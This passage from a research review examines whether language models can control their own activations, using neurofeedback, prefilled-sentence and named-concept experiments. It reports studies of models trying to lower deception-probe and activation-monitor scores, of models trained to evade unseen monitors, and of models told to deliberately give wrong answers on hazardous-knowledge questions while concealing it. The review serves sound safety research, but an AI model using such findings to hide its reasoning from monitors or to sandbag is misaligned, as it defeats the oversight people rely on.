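| Qwen3-8B | 19 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 30 |

The effects were also small, with standardised differences below 0.5 in every case. For the probe's output, the measure is again Cohen's $d$.

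A small effect can still be highly significant because the test compares each sentence with itself. If the probe's output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentences and is on average 0.02 higher under the first rule, then $d$ is only 0.1. But if the difference within each sentence has a standard deviation of 0.08, the average difference over 256 sentences has a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt{256} = 0.005$. The average difference is then four standard errors from zero, which would very rarely happen by chance.

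In a further experiment, Aoki and colleagues told the models that each score came from applying a trained probe to the activations produced by their reply. This didn't help, as only 38 of 120 tests were significant and $d$ was at most 0.25. The researchers infer that the models' difficulty does not come from the scoring rule being hidden. This inference goes somewhat too far, because the new prompt explained where the score came from but not that the probe measured sentiment, morality or truth, so the models still had to find the rewarded direction.

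### How negative the result is

Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models "do not demonstrate reliable control" over privileged representations. An abstract of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more strongly worded and omits "reliable", so that the models "do not demonstrate control". The omitted word matters because 45 significant tests are far more than chance would produce. If feedback had no effect, about 6 of 120 tests would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold before correction, and usually none would after correction.

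So the scoring rule did affect the models, but the published tests can't show by themselves whether it affected them in the way that control requires. The tests are one-sided and detect only differences in the predicted direction. If the probe's output moves strongly the wrong way, the $p$-value is close to 1 and the result counts as "not significant", just as it would if the output hadn't moved.

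The full table of results makes it possible to separate these cases. Of the 60 tests on the probe's output, leaving out the models' own reports, 24 were significant as predicted. But at least 13 had a $p$-value of 0.979 or more. A test in the opposite direction would have given these a $p$-value of 0.021 or less, and by chance one would expect only about one such result in 60. A stricter cut-off doesn't remove the problem. In 21 tests, the $p$-value in the predicted direction was below 0.001, while in at least 11 it was 0.996 or higher. (The tests share models and sentences, so they are not independent, and these comparisons with chance are rough.)

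The two Qwen models show how irregular the pattern is. In this table, "with" marks a significant shift in the rewarded direction, "against" marks a $p$-value of at least 0.979, and a dash marks anything in between:

| Model and dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | with | against | with | with | with |
| Qwen3-8B, ETHICS | – | against | with | with | with |
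| Qwen3-8B, True-False | with | against | against | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, sentiment | – | against | – | with | – |
| Qwen3-32B, ETHICS | against | with | against | against | against |
| Qwen3-32B, True-False | with | – | against | – | with |

A model might well be able to control some layers and not others, which would explain a mixture of "with" and dashes but not the shifts against the reward. Something other than successful control must have moved the activations in those sessions, and it could also have produced some of the shifts in the rewarded direction. One possible cause is the numbers themselves, which differ between the two rules and might change a sentence's activations whatever the model is trying to do.

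The first-layer results are another reason for caution. Four of the 12 first-layer tests on the probe's output were significant as predicted. At that layer, the attention heads can read only the starting vectors of earlier tokens, which contain no record of how the model processed the sentence on earlier turns. The first layer therefore can't detect that one way of processing the sentence scored higher than another, though it can respond to the digits of the score. A change of wording can't explain all of these results either, because on True-False, Qwen3-8B repeated the sentence exactly every time and still had a significant difference at the first layer.

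The results for Llama-3.1-70B are harder to dismiss. Six of its 15 tests on the probe's output were significant as predicted, and none of the 15 had a $p$-value near 1. All six were at the three middle depths, and each dataset contributed at least one. Weak control would produce similar results. However, this model also repeated the sentence exactly less often than the other three did, in 87.8% to 92.6% of replies, depending on the dataset. If the inexact replies were included in its averages, their different wording could explain part of the effect. It is also easy to find a pattern in one of four models after seeing the results, so this one would need to appear again in new sessions to be strong evidence.

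Aoki and colleagues base their negative conclusion partly on inconsistent results across models and datasets. This inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that language models in general can control their activations, but a weaker reason to doubt that any of them can, since one model may have learned something that another has not. A more useful test of a particular model would check whether its activations follow the reward across many sentences and directions, and whether they do so again when the experiment is repeated.

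The team designed the task so that success would be sufficient to show that a model can use privileged access to control its activations. Failure would not show that it can't, because a model could have some control and still not discover, within 50 turns, what the score rewards. The team also notes that it tested only three features and that more capable or differently trained models might do better.

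The claim that success would be sufficient also holds only if "success" means more than a significant difference between the two scoring rules. The first-layer results suggest that such a difference can arise without the model using any information about its own activations.

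## The view that a few models have slight control

When Aoki and colleagues kept the sentence the same, some activations shifted in the rewarded direction and others in the opposite direction. Baldelli and colleagues ran four experiments that help distinguish weak control from side effects of the scores. They measured 42 readouts, had models write sentences for each other, and compared real scores with random ones under instructions to maximise and to minimise.

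### Readouts that are hard to guess

The readouts, most of which the team chose to be hard to guess from the text, fall into four families:

| Family | What the readouts measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | Sentiment, morality and truthfulness | 6 |
| Principal-component bands | Random directions along which activations vary a moderate amount or very little | 12 |
| Encoder residuals | Directions in the part of the activations that a second model's summary of the sentence does not predict | 12 |
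| Trajectory geometry | How sharply the activations turn from one token to the next | 12 |

The team took most of these readings one-third and two-thirds of the way through the network. The concept probes are logistic regressions, which classified 73% to 95% of held-out examples correctly.

For the second family, the team computed the principal components of each model's activations on 20,000 sentences from the web and grouped them into three bands, starting at components 20, 200 and 1,000. In each band, the team drew 100 random directions, scored 2,000 sentences along each one, and kept the two directions whose scores were hardest to predict from simple facts, such as the length of the sentence and its words, and from the probability the model assigned to the sentence. The bands leave out the first components, which were the easiest to move in Ji-An and colleagues' experiments, so an average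 over all 42 readouts probably understates how far a model can move its activations along the easiest directions.

The third family uses a sentence encoder, a separate model that summarises a sentence $s$ as one vector $e(s)$. The team fitted a linear map $A$ that predicts the subject model's average activation $\bar h(s)$ from this summary, and kept what the prediction missed:

$$\text{residual}(s) = \bar h(s) - A\,e(s).$$

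If the average activation is $(1.0, 1.0, 1.0)$ and the map predicts $(0.9, 1.2, 1.0)$, the residual is $(0.1, -0.2, 0)$. At each depth, the readouts are the two directions along which the residuals vary most, plus four random directions that passed the same filter as the bands.

The last family doesn't use a fixed direction. It treats the activations on successive tokens as points along a path, where $\delta_j = h_{j+1} - h_j$ is the step from one token to the next. Curvature is the average angle between a step and the one after it. Another readout, step change, is the average of

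$$\frac{\lVert \delta_{j+1} - \delta_j \rVert}{\lVert \delta_j \rVert}.$$

Suppose three tokens have activations $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The two steps are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the path turns by 90 degrees and the step change is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Other readouts in this family measure curvature over steps of two or three tokens, or compare curvature at different depths.

A writer might be able to learn from the text how to make a path turn more sharply, even though it is hard to guess what to write. The filter removes only simple statistics, and the encoder residuals still depend on the words in a way that the linear map doesn't capture. Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a writer could learn from the text alone to move these readouts, by separating the model that writes from the model that produces the score.

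### Models that write for each other

The first experiment used five models: Gemma-4-31B from Google, Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In each session, a writer model saw a fixed opening sentence and its score, then wrote a new sentence of 10 to 20 words on every turn, up to turn 20. Its instructions were to make the score as high or as low as possible. In some sessions the writer was also told what the readout measured, while in others it was told only that there was a hidden criterion.

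In one session, Qwen3.5-27B was writing for itself and trying to maximise a readout from the principal-component bands. The opening sentence, about subcontractors, scored 61. Qwen then wrote about an ancient library with powerful secrets, which scored 78, and continued the theme with a sentence about a glowing artifact and its ancient secrets, which scored only 21. Continuing a theme is a natural surface strategy, but here it failed at the first attempt.

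The writer could be the subject model itself or one of the other four. When Gemma writes for Qwen, Gemma chooses the words, but the scores come from Qwen's activations on those words. The team ran all 25 pairings and measured how much real feedback changed the readouts in each. For a writer $W$, a subject $S$, an objective $o$ (maximise or minimise) and a turn $t$, the control effect is

$$\tau_t^{o}(W \to S) = \operatorname{mean}\big(x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{random}}\big),$$

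where $x_t^{\text{real}}$ is the readout's value in a session with real scores, $x_t^{\text{random}}$ is its value in matching sessions where the writer saw random numbers, and the mean runs over readouts and sentences. The objective difference is then $\tau_t^{\max} - \tau_t^{\min}$.

Suppose that under "maximise" a readout ends at 56 with real scores and 53 with random ones, and that under "minimise" it ends at 49 with real scores and 51 with random ones. The control effects are $+3$ and $-2$, so the objective difference is 5. Subtracting the random-score results removes changes that would happen in any long conversation. Subtracting one control effect from the other also removes any effect that real scores have regardless of the instruction.

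To compare pairings, the team reversed the sign of the control effect under "minimise", so that a positive number always means movement in the instructed direction. Baldelli and colleagues call this the oriented control effect. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Writer | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 |

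Model A moves its own readouts by 12 points, while B and C move them by only 3 and 1. This looks like an advantage from privileged access until one notices that A also moves the readouts of B and C by 10 and 9 points. Model A is simply a good writer. To allow for this, the team fitted an additive formula to the pairs in which writer and subject differ:

$$\text{effect of } W \text{ on } S \approx m + a_W + b_S.$$

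Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's competence (how much better than average it moves anyone's readouts), and $b_S$ is the subject's susceptibility (how much more than average its readouts move under any writer). In the example, the average is 4, A's competence is $+6$ and its susceptibility is $+1$. The formula therefore predicts that A will move its own readouts by $4 + 6 + 1 = 11$ points. The table has 12, so 1 point is left over. This remainder is the diagonal excess, named after the diagonal of the table, where each model writes for itself:

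$$\text{excess}_S = \text{effect of } S \text{ on itself} - (m + a_S + b_S).$$

If a model used its own activations to choose better words, which is explanation (ii), its excess should be positive.

### What the exchange of writers revealed

By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts by 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. A shift of 24 points is large, since the 1st and 99th percentiles of the reference sentences are 100 points apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move a sentence from the median to about the 87th percentile.

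But Gemma and Qwen moved the readouts of other models by similar amounts, and the additive formula predicted their effects on themselves. No model had a diagonal excess significantly above zero. So, as far as this test can detect, a model writing for itself does no better than an equally competent outside writer. This result is compatible with *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, which describes privileged access in general as possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

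The result doesn't completely exclude (ii). The other pairs scatter around the prediction, so the test could have missed an advantage of a point or so. Some uses of privileged access could also raise a model's competence in the formula instead of its excess. Suppose Gemma judges how positive a sentence is from its own activations and uses this judgement to write for Qwen. If the two models represent sentiment similarly, this would help Gemma with Qwen's sentiment readout as much as with its own. This problem is less serious for the random directions, which the team drew separately in each model's activations.

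The diagonal excess also can't be used to test (iii), that the subject changes how it processes the sentences. Such a subject would move its readouts whoever wrote the words, so the formula would count the movement as susceptibility. Baldelli and colleagues instead limit how large (iii) could be by using the two weakest writers, Mistral and OLMo, which did not move the readouts of any subject, including Gemma and Qwen. If, say, 10 of Gemma's 24 points had come from how it processed sentences, its readouts should also have moved by about 10 points when Mistral or OLMo was writing. They didn't, so most of the 24 points must have come from Gemma's choice of words.

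This limit may be looser than it appears. A subject can learn to adjust its processing only if the scores show what works, and a score for a new sentence mostly reflects the new words. Two scores for the same sentence would be easier to learn from. Mistral repeated its previous sentence word for word in only 1.8% of cases and OLMo almost never did, compared with 28.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 21.6% for Gemma. Gemma therefore had fewer chances to learn about its own processing when Mistral or OLMo wrote than when it wrote for itself. Repetition might also explain part of the difference in competence, since repeating a sentence that scored well is an easy way to keep the score up.

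The experiment supports Aoki and colleagues' suspicion that success in free writing can come from patterns in the text. This also applies to readouts with no obvious meaning. A writer without access to the subject's activations can learn how to move these readouts by seeing at most 20 sentences and their scores.

### One sentence for thirty turns

In the second experiment, the researchers prefilled the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns and gave its score in the next message. They used 40 sentences and ten models, the original five plus Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-12B and three other Qwen models. With the sentence fixed, neither (i) nor (ii) can change the score, so Baldelli and colleagues count a significant positive objective difference as evidence of control.

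| Model | Objective difference at turn 30 | When it appears | Effect of disclosing the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 points | Within the first few turns | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 points | Within the first few turns | None |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 points | In the last turns | At turn 30, visible only with disclosure |
| The other seven | Within 0.2 points of zero | – | – |

Even the largest of these effects, an objective difference of 1.8, is tiny. It corresponds to an average movement of 0.9 points under each instruction, about a twelfth of the 11 points by which Qwen3.5-27B moved its readouts when it wrote freely. Under the bell-curve assumption, the difference is roughly the distance between the 48th and 52nd percentiles of ordinary sentences.

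Gemma moved its readouts more than twice as far as Qwen3.5-27B in free writing, but less than a quarter as far on fixed sentences. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but finding sentences that score well and changing one's own processing could plausibly be separate skills.

With disclosure, the prompt named a concept to aim for in only six of the 42 readouts, the concept probes. For a sentiment readout, it explained that the score came from a classifier for positive and negative sentiment. For a readout from the bands, it mentioned only a fixed direction among certain principal components, without specifying the direction. An average over all 42 readouts could therefore hide a benefit confined to the six concept probes. Still, disclosure didn't change the results of the two Qwen models, so whatever moves their readouts doesn't require an explanation of the score.

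In both Qwen models, most of the effect appeared two-thirds of the way through the network, while the readouts at one-third barely changed. This fits the weak implicit control that Ji-An and colleagues found in early layers. But side effects of the instruction and the scores should also grow with depth, so this pattern is only weak evidence for control.

### How far to trust the small effects

If none of the ten models had any control, about 0.25 of them would be expected to have a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, but three did. Chance variation between sentences is therefore an unlikely explanation. Baldelli and colleagues computed the intervals by bootstrapping over the 40 sentences, which means repeatedly drawing 40 at random, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculating the average each time. However, they did not resample the 42 readouts, so the intervals indicate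 how much the result might change with other sentences, but not with other readouts.

Suppose the scores have a side effect that shifts a model's activations in the same way on every sentence. The shift will raise some readouts and lower others, since the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The average change would be zero over infinitely many random directions, but over 42 readouts it will usually be slightly positive or negative. Because the side effect is the same for all sentences, resampling the sentences will make this chance average look like a reliable result.

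How serious this is depends on how much the objective difference varies between readouts. To take two invented values, if the standard deviation is 6 points, an average over 42 independent readouts has a standard error of $6/\sqrt{42} \approx 0.93$, and 1.8 points is only about two standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standard error is 0.31, and 1.8 points is almost six standard errors from zero. The 42 readouts are also not fully independent. For instance, several in the last family measure the curvature of the same path over steps of different lengths.

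A side effect of real scores can influence the objective difference only if it depends on the instruction, because any effect that is equal under both instructions cancels. The random sessions might introduce such a dependence. A fixed sentence gets similar scores from turn to turn, apart from gradual drift, whereas random scores vary widely between 0 and 100. A model told to maximise might react differently to a steady 52 than a model told to minimise, and the difference between reactions to steady and to widely varying scores might also depend on the instruction. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this, and trust only effects that are large, last over many turns and remain after averaging over readouts. The two Qwen effects meet the last two conditions but are hardly large. Gemma's effect appeared only in the last turns.

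The team considered a control session in which the model would see scores from another session, as in human sham feedback. Repeating a session's own scores in the same order would reproduce that session exactly, because the sentence is fixed and the models don't sample at random. Using scores from another sentence would require an arbitrary choice of sentence. Shuffling a session's own scores would have kept their distribution, but the team decided that this would take too much computing power.

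If the effect is control, it is unclear how a model learned it. The model sees each score rounded to a whole number, so the smallest difference it can see is one point, while the average movement under each instruction for Qwen3.5-27B is 0.9 points. Some readouts may well have moved further, but the feedback still contained little variation to learn from, far less than Koizumi and colleagues' participants had. The effect in the two Qwen models also appears within a few turns and then persists, which is surprising because trial-and-error learning would more naturally produce gradual improvement.

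Baldelli and colleagues leave the cause open. They propose causal interventions, which change activations inside the model, to find out how the digits of a score influence the activations on the sentence. For example, researchers could remove the information that attention carries from the score messages to the sentence. If the objective difference persisted, it couldn't depend on direct attention from the sentence's tokens to the scores.

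The three positive models aren't three independent cases either, because Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B are successive releases of the same size from one developer and may share whatever produces the effect. Qwen3-32B had no measurable effect, so the cause isn't common to all Qwen models. That model also had the fewest significant results in Aoki and colleagues' fixed-sentence test, so the two studies agree reasonably well on it.

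All ten models have between 9 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out that larger or more capable models have more control. But size may not predict control well, since an 8-billion-parameter model did best in *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, which tested models of up to 744 billion parameters. No other group appears to have published a replication of the Baldelli study, so the case for slight control depends on one set of readouts and one set of sentences.

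### Scores from activation monitors

The last two experiments replaced the readouts with activation monitors for six concepts: truthfulness, deceptiveness, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. Eight of the ten models repeated a sentence the monitor had flagged and tried to raise or lower its score. In some sessions, the instructions named the concept and suggested a way to influence the score.

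Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the scores as instructed. The only positive objective difference was Qwen3.5-27B's, at about one point from turn 6 to turn 20, in sessions that did not disclose the concept. This model's scores rose under both instructions compared with random feedback, but more under "maximise". If a score rises by 3 points under "maximise" and by 2 under the instruction to lower it, the objective difference is 1, even though the attempt to lower the score failed. A positive objective difference therefore doesn't show that a model can move a score in both directions, and a model trying to hide would need to lower it.

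Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which had small positive effects on the 42 readouts, had none on the monitors. Three other models had a negative objective difference of up to one point, mostly because telling them what the monitor detected and asking them to lower its score raised the score instead. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* found a similar asymmetry with named concepts. As Baldelli and colleagues describe it, models could strengthen a concept in their activations on request, but when told not to think about the concept, they reduced it only to its level when unmentioned.

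In the final experiment, the models could reason in writing before each repetition of the sentence. This made the results much noisier and produced no lasting positive effect on average. The objective difference of Qwen3.5-27B reached 5 points in the early turns but was negative from turn 7. On the truthfulness monitor alone, without disclosure, it stayed positive from the second turn on. The same model had lasting positive effects on the deceptiveness and sentiment monitors in the experiment without reasoning. With eight models, six monitors and two disclosure conditions, there are 96 chances to find such an effect in each experiment, and Baldelli and colleagues don't treat the results for single monitors as control. But all three lasting effects come from the model with the largest effect on the 42 readouts, so that model is a good candidate for a repeat of the experiment.

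Reluctance could explain some of the failures. In a preliminary test, another model judged whether six of the models were willing to do the task, and found them willing in 77% (Qwen3-32B) to 99% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-4-31B was willing in 98% of cases and still didn't lower the scores.

Baldelli and colleagues think neurofeedback can estimate an upper limit on this threat because it makes the task artificially easy. In ordinary use, a model wouldn't see the monitor's score after every reply. However, the limit applies only to what a model can learn within a conversation. In a 2025 study, McGuinness and colleagues trained models to hide harmless concepts from monitors and found that the models could then evade monitors they hadn't encountered in training.

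The monitors' scores on the same sentence also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This drift didn't depend on any attempt at control. The objective difference removes it, but someone using a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold can't subtract it that way. For these models, a long conversation changed the scores far more than the models could change them on purpose.

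## Is the difficulty in changing a state or in finding which one is rewarded?

A model that fails Aoki and colleagues' hidden-target test may be unable to shift its activations in the rewarded direction, or it may never find out which direction is rewarded. Other researchers have told models which concept to strengthen, so that they don't have to search for it, and almost every model tried can strengthen the named concept.

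### Copying a sentence while thinking of something else

Lindsey (2025) introduced the basic task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experimenter tells a model to write a given sentence and nothing else while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, the experimenter tells the model not to think about the word. The model writes the same sentence in both conditions, so any difference in its activations during that sentence must come from the instruction.

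To measure how strongly a model represents the word, Lindsey computed a concept vector. He prompted the model with "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. The readout is the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation on each token of the copied sentence. It is much like the readouts in the neurofeedback studies, except that the prompt names the concept being measured.

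All nine Claude models in the main comparison, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the network and was typically larger in older, less capable models. In Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, this representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the models wrote.

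Any word in a prompt leaves some trace in later activations, and a model might react to positive or negative wording near the word without following the instruction. Lindsey therefore tried other phrasings on Opus 4.1. The gap between "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" and a version that threatened punishment was about as large as the gap between the direct instructions. It shrank or disappeared when the reward or punishment depended on the user thinking about aquariums, or when the user only mentioned thinking about them often or not often. So the effect depends on whether the prompt gives the model itself a reason to think about the word.

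Later studies support the result. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, a replication on 14 open-weight models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters, found the gap in every model, with no clear trend by size. The sentences were prefilled, so the models could not choose the words. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extended the task to a model that processes images. While the model produced the sentence "This is a photo of a Y", its representation of X was stronger when it was told to imagine X than when it was told not to think about X, for 95% to 99% of concepts at layers 37 to 61. For an unrelated concept Z, the share was 35% to 59%, so the instruction to imagine X did not simply strengthen every concept.

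### How precisely models can adjust a concept

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 50 neutral sentences. It projected each token's activation onto a concept vector, without dividing by the activation's length, and compared the projections under different instructions.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
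| Think about the concept | Every model strengthened it |
| Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 | Nearly every model produced the four levels in the right order |
| Think about it only at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the sentence | The concept became stronger in the right place, most reliably at the end |
| Think about it only at a particular layer | No model could do this |

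The team combined six measures into one score by taking their geometric mean, which keeps a model from ranking highly on one strong measure alone. A score of 0 means no control and 1 means perfect control. The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538.

Gemma 3 27B could also control its activations during a harder task, in which it factored polynomials while thinking about a named concept. Its accuracy ranged from 96% at the easiest level to 11% at the hardest. The concept was still more strongly represented in its activations than usual, although the effect was uncertain at the hardest level, and the instruction to think about the concept did not make its answers less accurate. No stage of training explicitly taught these models to do this. Across published training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the score rose from about 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.42 at the end.

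*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can't be explained by attention only copying the word "bread" from the instruction onto the sentence. The researchers read activations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Applied to one activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

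In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the prompt. In another trial, the model was asked to silently count the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. An instruction can therefore start a calculation whose result appears in activations on unrelated words.

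But this kind of control may cover only a small part of a model's activations. Combinations of a few of these word directions, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. They report that similar instructions cannot change the part of a text's representation that lies outside the J-space. If that is right, models can adjust the part of their activations closest to words, but the random directions in the test by Baldelli and colleagues depend mostly on the rest.

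### Why strengthening is easier than suppressing

Telling a model not to think about a concept has a much weaker effect than telling it to. Kowalski and colleagues found that the instruction lowers the concept to about the level it has when nobody mentions it, but rarely below. In other measurements, the concept stayed somewhat above that level. In the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the target almost never appeared in the lens without an instruction, but it sometimes did when the model was told to ignore it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a suppressed concept is easier to recover from activations than an absent one, but harder than one that the prompt simply mentions. These studies use different measures, so their results may not conflict.

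The copying task leaves little to suppress. One of the sentences is "The bus was crowded, but I found a seat near the back", which has nothing to do with bread. The model can avoid adding bread-related activation, but there is almost none to remove. To hide deception from a monitor, by contrast, a model would have to weaken activations that its words or current task produce.

 

Kowalski and colleagues calibrated linear probes to a 1% false-positive rate on trials without an instruction. In most of the nine models they examined this way, the probes flagged nearly every "think" trial but only 5% to 21% of the "do not think" trials. The team treats the missed trials as successful hiding. But if the concept is about as weak on those trials as when nobody has mentioned it, the probe is right not to flag it. The model would be hiding the concept if it were still using it while the probe missed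 it.

*Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports a test in which Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were told to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these questions fell from 74% to 22%. In one condition, the prompt also said that a researcher was reading the model's activations with a deception probe, and told the model to suppress whatever the probe detected. Both models still gave wrong answers, and the probe detected the deception at least as well as before, within the margin of error. The prompt had specified what to suppress, so the models' difficulty was in changing the state.

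### Whether following a named instruction is control

Strengthening a named concept on a fixed sentence counts as control under Baldelli and colleagues' definition, because the activations change as instructed while the words stay the same. It does not meet the stricter standard of privileged access, because anyone who reads the prompt knows the target.

The model also doesn't need information about its own activations to do this. Lindsey suggests that an instruction to think about aquariums marks the word as worth attending to, so attention heads carry more information about it to later tokens. He suspects this mechanism developed to handle requests to talk about a topic, and notes that it may not require introspection. The replication's finding that a 270-million-parameter model can do the same makes a simple mechanism more plausible.

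A heater on a timer runs without measuring the room's temperature, which engineers call open-loop control. Adding a thermostat makes the control closed-loop, because the heater then uses the measured temperature to correct its output. The named-target experiments show open-loop control. Neurofeedback tests whether a model can use the score for closed-loop control.

This distinction helps explain why telling models what the score measured rarely helped in the Baldelli study. Suppose a model learns that the score measures sentiment, and the instruction to maximise it leads the model to think of something cheerful. If this raises the readout by 5 points whether the scores are real or random, the control effect is $5 - 5 = 0$, because the subtraction removes the effect of the instruction itself. The result therefore shows that disclosure rarely helped models use the feedback, but they may still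 be able to strengthen a concept on request. Comparing the first turn under "maximise" and "minimise", before the model has seen any score, would measure the effect of the instruction alone.

### What a model must do to learn from the score

When the target is hidden, a model has to vary its activations, keep a trace of each variation, match it to its score, and reproduce the variation that scored better. All of this is easier if the model can write freely. It can vary its activations by writing different sentences, the conversation keeps each sentence next to its score, and the model can repeat a sentence that scored well or write a similar one.

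Fixing the sentence removes most of the variation in a model's activations between attempts. In the Baldelli experiment the researchers prefilled the sentence, and in the Aoki experiment the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Random sampling would have added little variation, because the task allows only one sentence. Sampling also happens after the model has computed the activations for that token, so it adds no noise to them. A person's brain activity, by contrast, fluctuates between attempts even when the picture stays the same.

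Scores like 52, 52, 53, 52 give the model very little to learn from. It could create variation by thinking of the sea on one turn and of bread on the next, but it would have to plan this without writing anything down. Letting the model reason in writing before the sentence removes this obstacle, but it brought no lasting improvement in the Baldelli study.

The order of the layers makes it harder for a model to use the traces. An activation at layer $l$ can draw on earlier tokens only through their activations at layer $l-1$ or below:

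$$h_i^{(l)} \ \text{depends on}\ h_j^{(k)} \ \text{only for}\ j < i,\ k \le l-1.$$

If the score measures layer 20, the model can't directly use its layer-20 activations from earlier turns to adjust layer 20 on the next turn, but it can use traces in the layers below, which contain much of the same information because each layer only adds to the vector. It then has to compare the earlier attempts, relate them to the scores and produce the better variation, all within 20 layers. Written reasoning relaxes this limit too, because every word the model writes enters the network again at the first layer.

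Reproducing a good variation is also harder without a name for it. When a prompt says "aquariums", attention heads can read from that word. An unnamed shift exists only in the activations of an earlier copy of the sentence, and many other copies have nearly identical activations.

### Learning from rewards in a prompt

Language models have often been poor at learning by trial and error, even when their choices are visible in the text. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons that give a reward with different, unknown probabilities. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that encouraged written reasoning and summarised the past results. In most other cases, the models settled on one button too early or kept spreading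 their choices almost evenly.

In *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models classify texts and told them only whether each answer was right. Models that were shown all of their past attempts did badly because they explored too little. They learned much better when the researchers built each prompt from a random selection of past successes, which supplied the variation that the models had failed to produce themselves.

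Later results are mixed. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that Gemma 2 models tended to stick with the best option they had tried so far, and often failed to act on a correct strategy they had just described. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Is Enough* that models could improve at number puzzles, creative writing and simulated science tasks over repeated attempts when they saw a numerical reward after each attempt. In the free-writing experiment by Baldelli and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B learned from the scores which sentences to write, while three other current open-weight models learned almost nothing.

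Those two models are also the only ones of the five that had a measurable effect with a fixed sentence. This fits the idea that finding the rewarded direction is a large part of the difficulty, because a model that can't learn from scores can't find it. But the evidence is weak, because if two of the five models had an effect for unrelated reasons, there would be a one-in-ten chance that they were the same two.

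### Searching in thousands of dimensions

A simple calculation illustrates how hard the search could be. Suppose that a model's activations vary randomly and independently in $d$ dimensions, and that each score exactly reports the projection onto an unknown direction $w$ of length 1. After $T$ trials, with $T$ smaller than $d$, the scores reveal the part of $w$ that lies in the $T$-dimensional space spanned by the variations, and nothing about the rest. Since $w$ has no preferred orientation, each dimension contains on average $1/d$ of its squared length, so the known part contains $T/d$. The cosine between the model's best estimate and the true direction is therefore about

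$$\cos(\hat w, w) \approx \sqrt{T/d}.$$

For 30 trials in 5,120 dimensions, this gives 0.08, which means that a shift along the estimated direction moves the readout by only 8% of what the same shift along the true direction would achieve. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take 1,280 trials. The search is much easier if both the variation and the target are confined to fewer dimensions:

| Dimensions | Cosine after 30 trials | Cosine after 50 trials |
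|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The rows for 32 and 128 dimensions correspond to the range that Ji-An and colleagues estimated models can control. If the estimate is roughly right, 30 trials could be enough in principle. Results in a real session would be worse than those in the table, because the scores are rounded and successive variations are small and similar to each other.

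Confining the variation helps only if the target lies in the same few dimensions. If a model varies its activations in 50 dimensions but the target points in a random direction among all 5,120, only about $\sqrt{50/5120} = 0.10$ of the target's length lies where the model can reach it. Combining this with the 0.77 from the table gives

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{30}{50}} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{50}{5120}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{30}{5120}} \approx 0.08,$$

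exactly the result without any confinement. The model finds the reachable part of the target more quickly, but that part is too small to make a difference. With such a target, changing the state is as much of a problem as finding the right change.

The same applies to a model that searches by thinking of different words. If concept vectors are oriented randomly relative to the target, even the best of 10,000 words would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with it. A model could therefore be very good at thinking of a requested word, such as "aquariums", and still barely move a random readout, even if it were told the best word.

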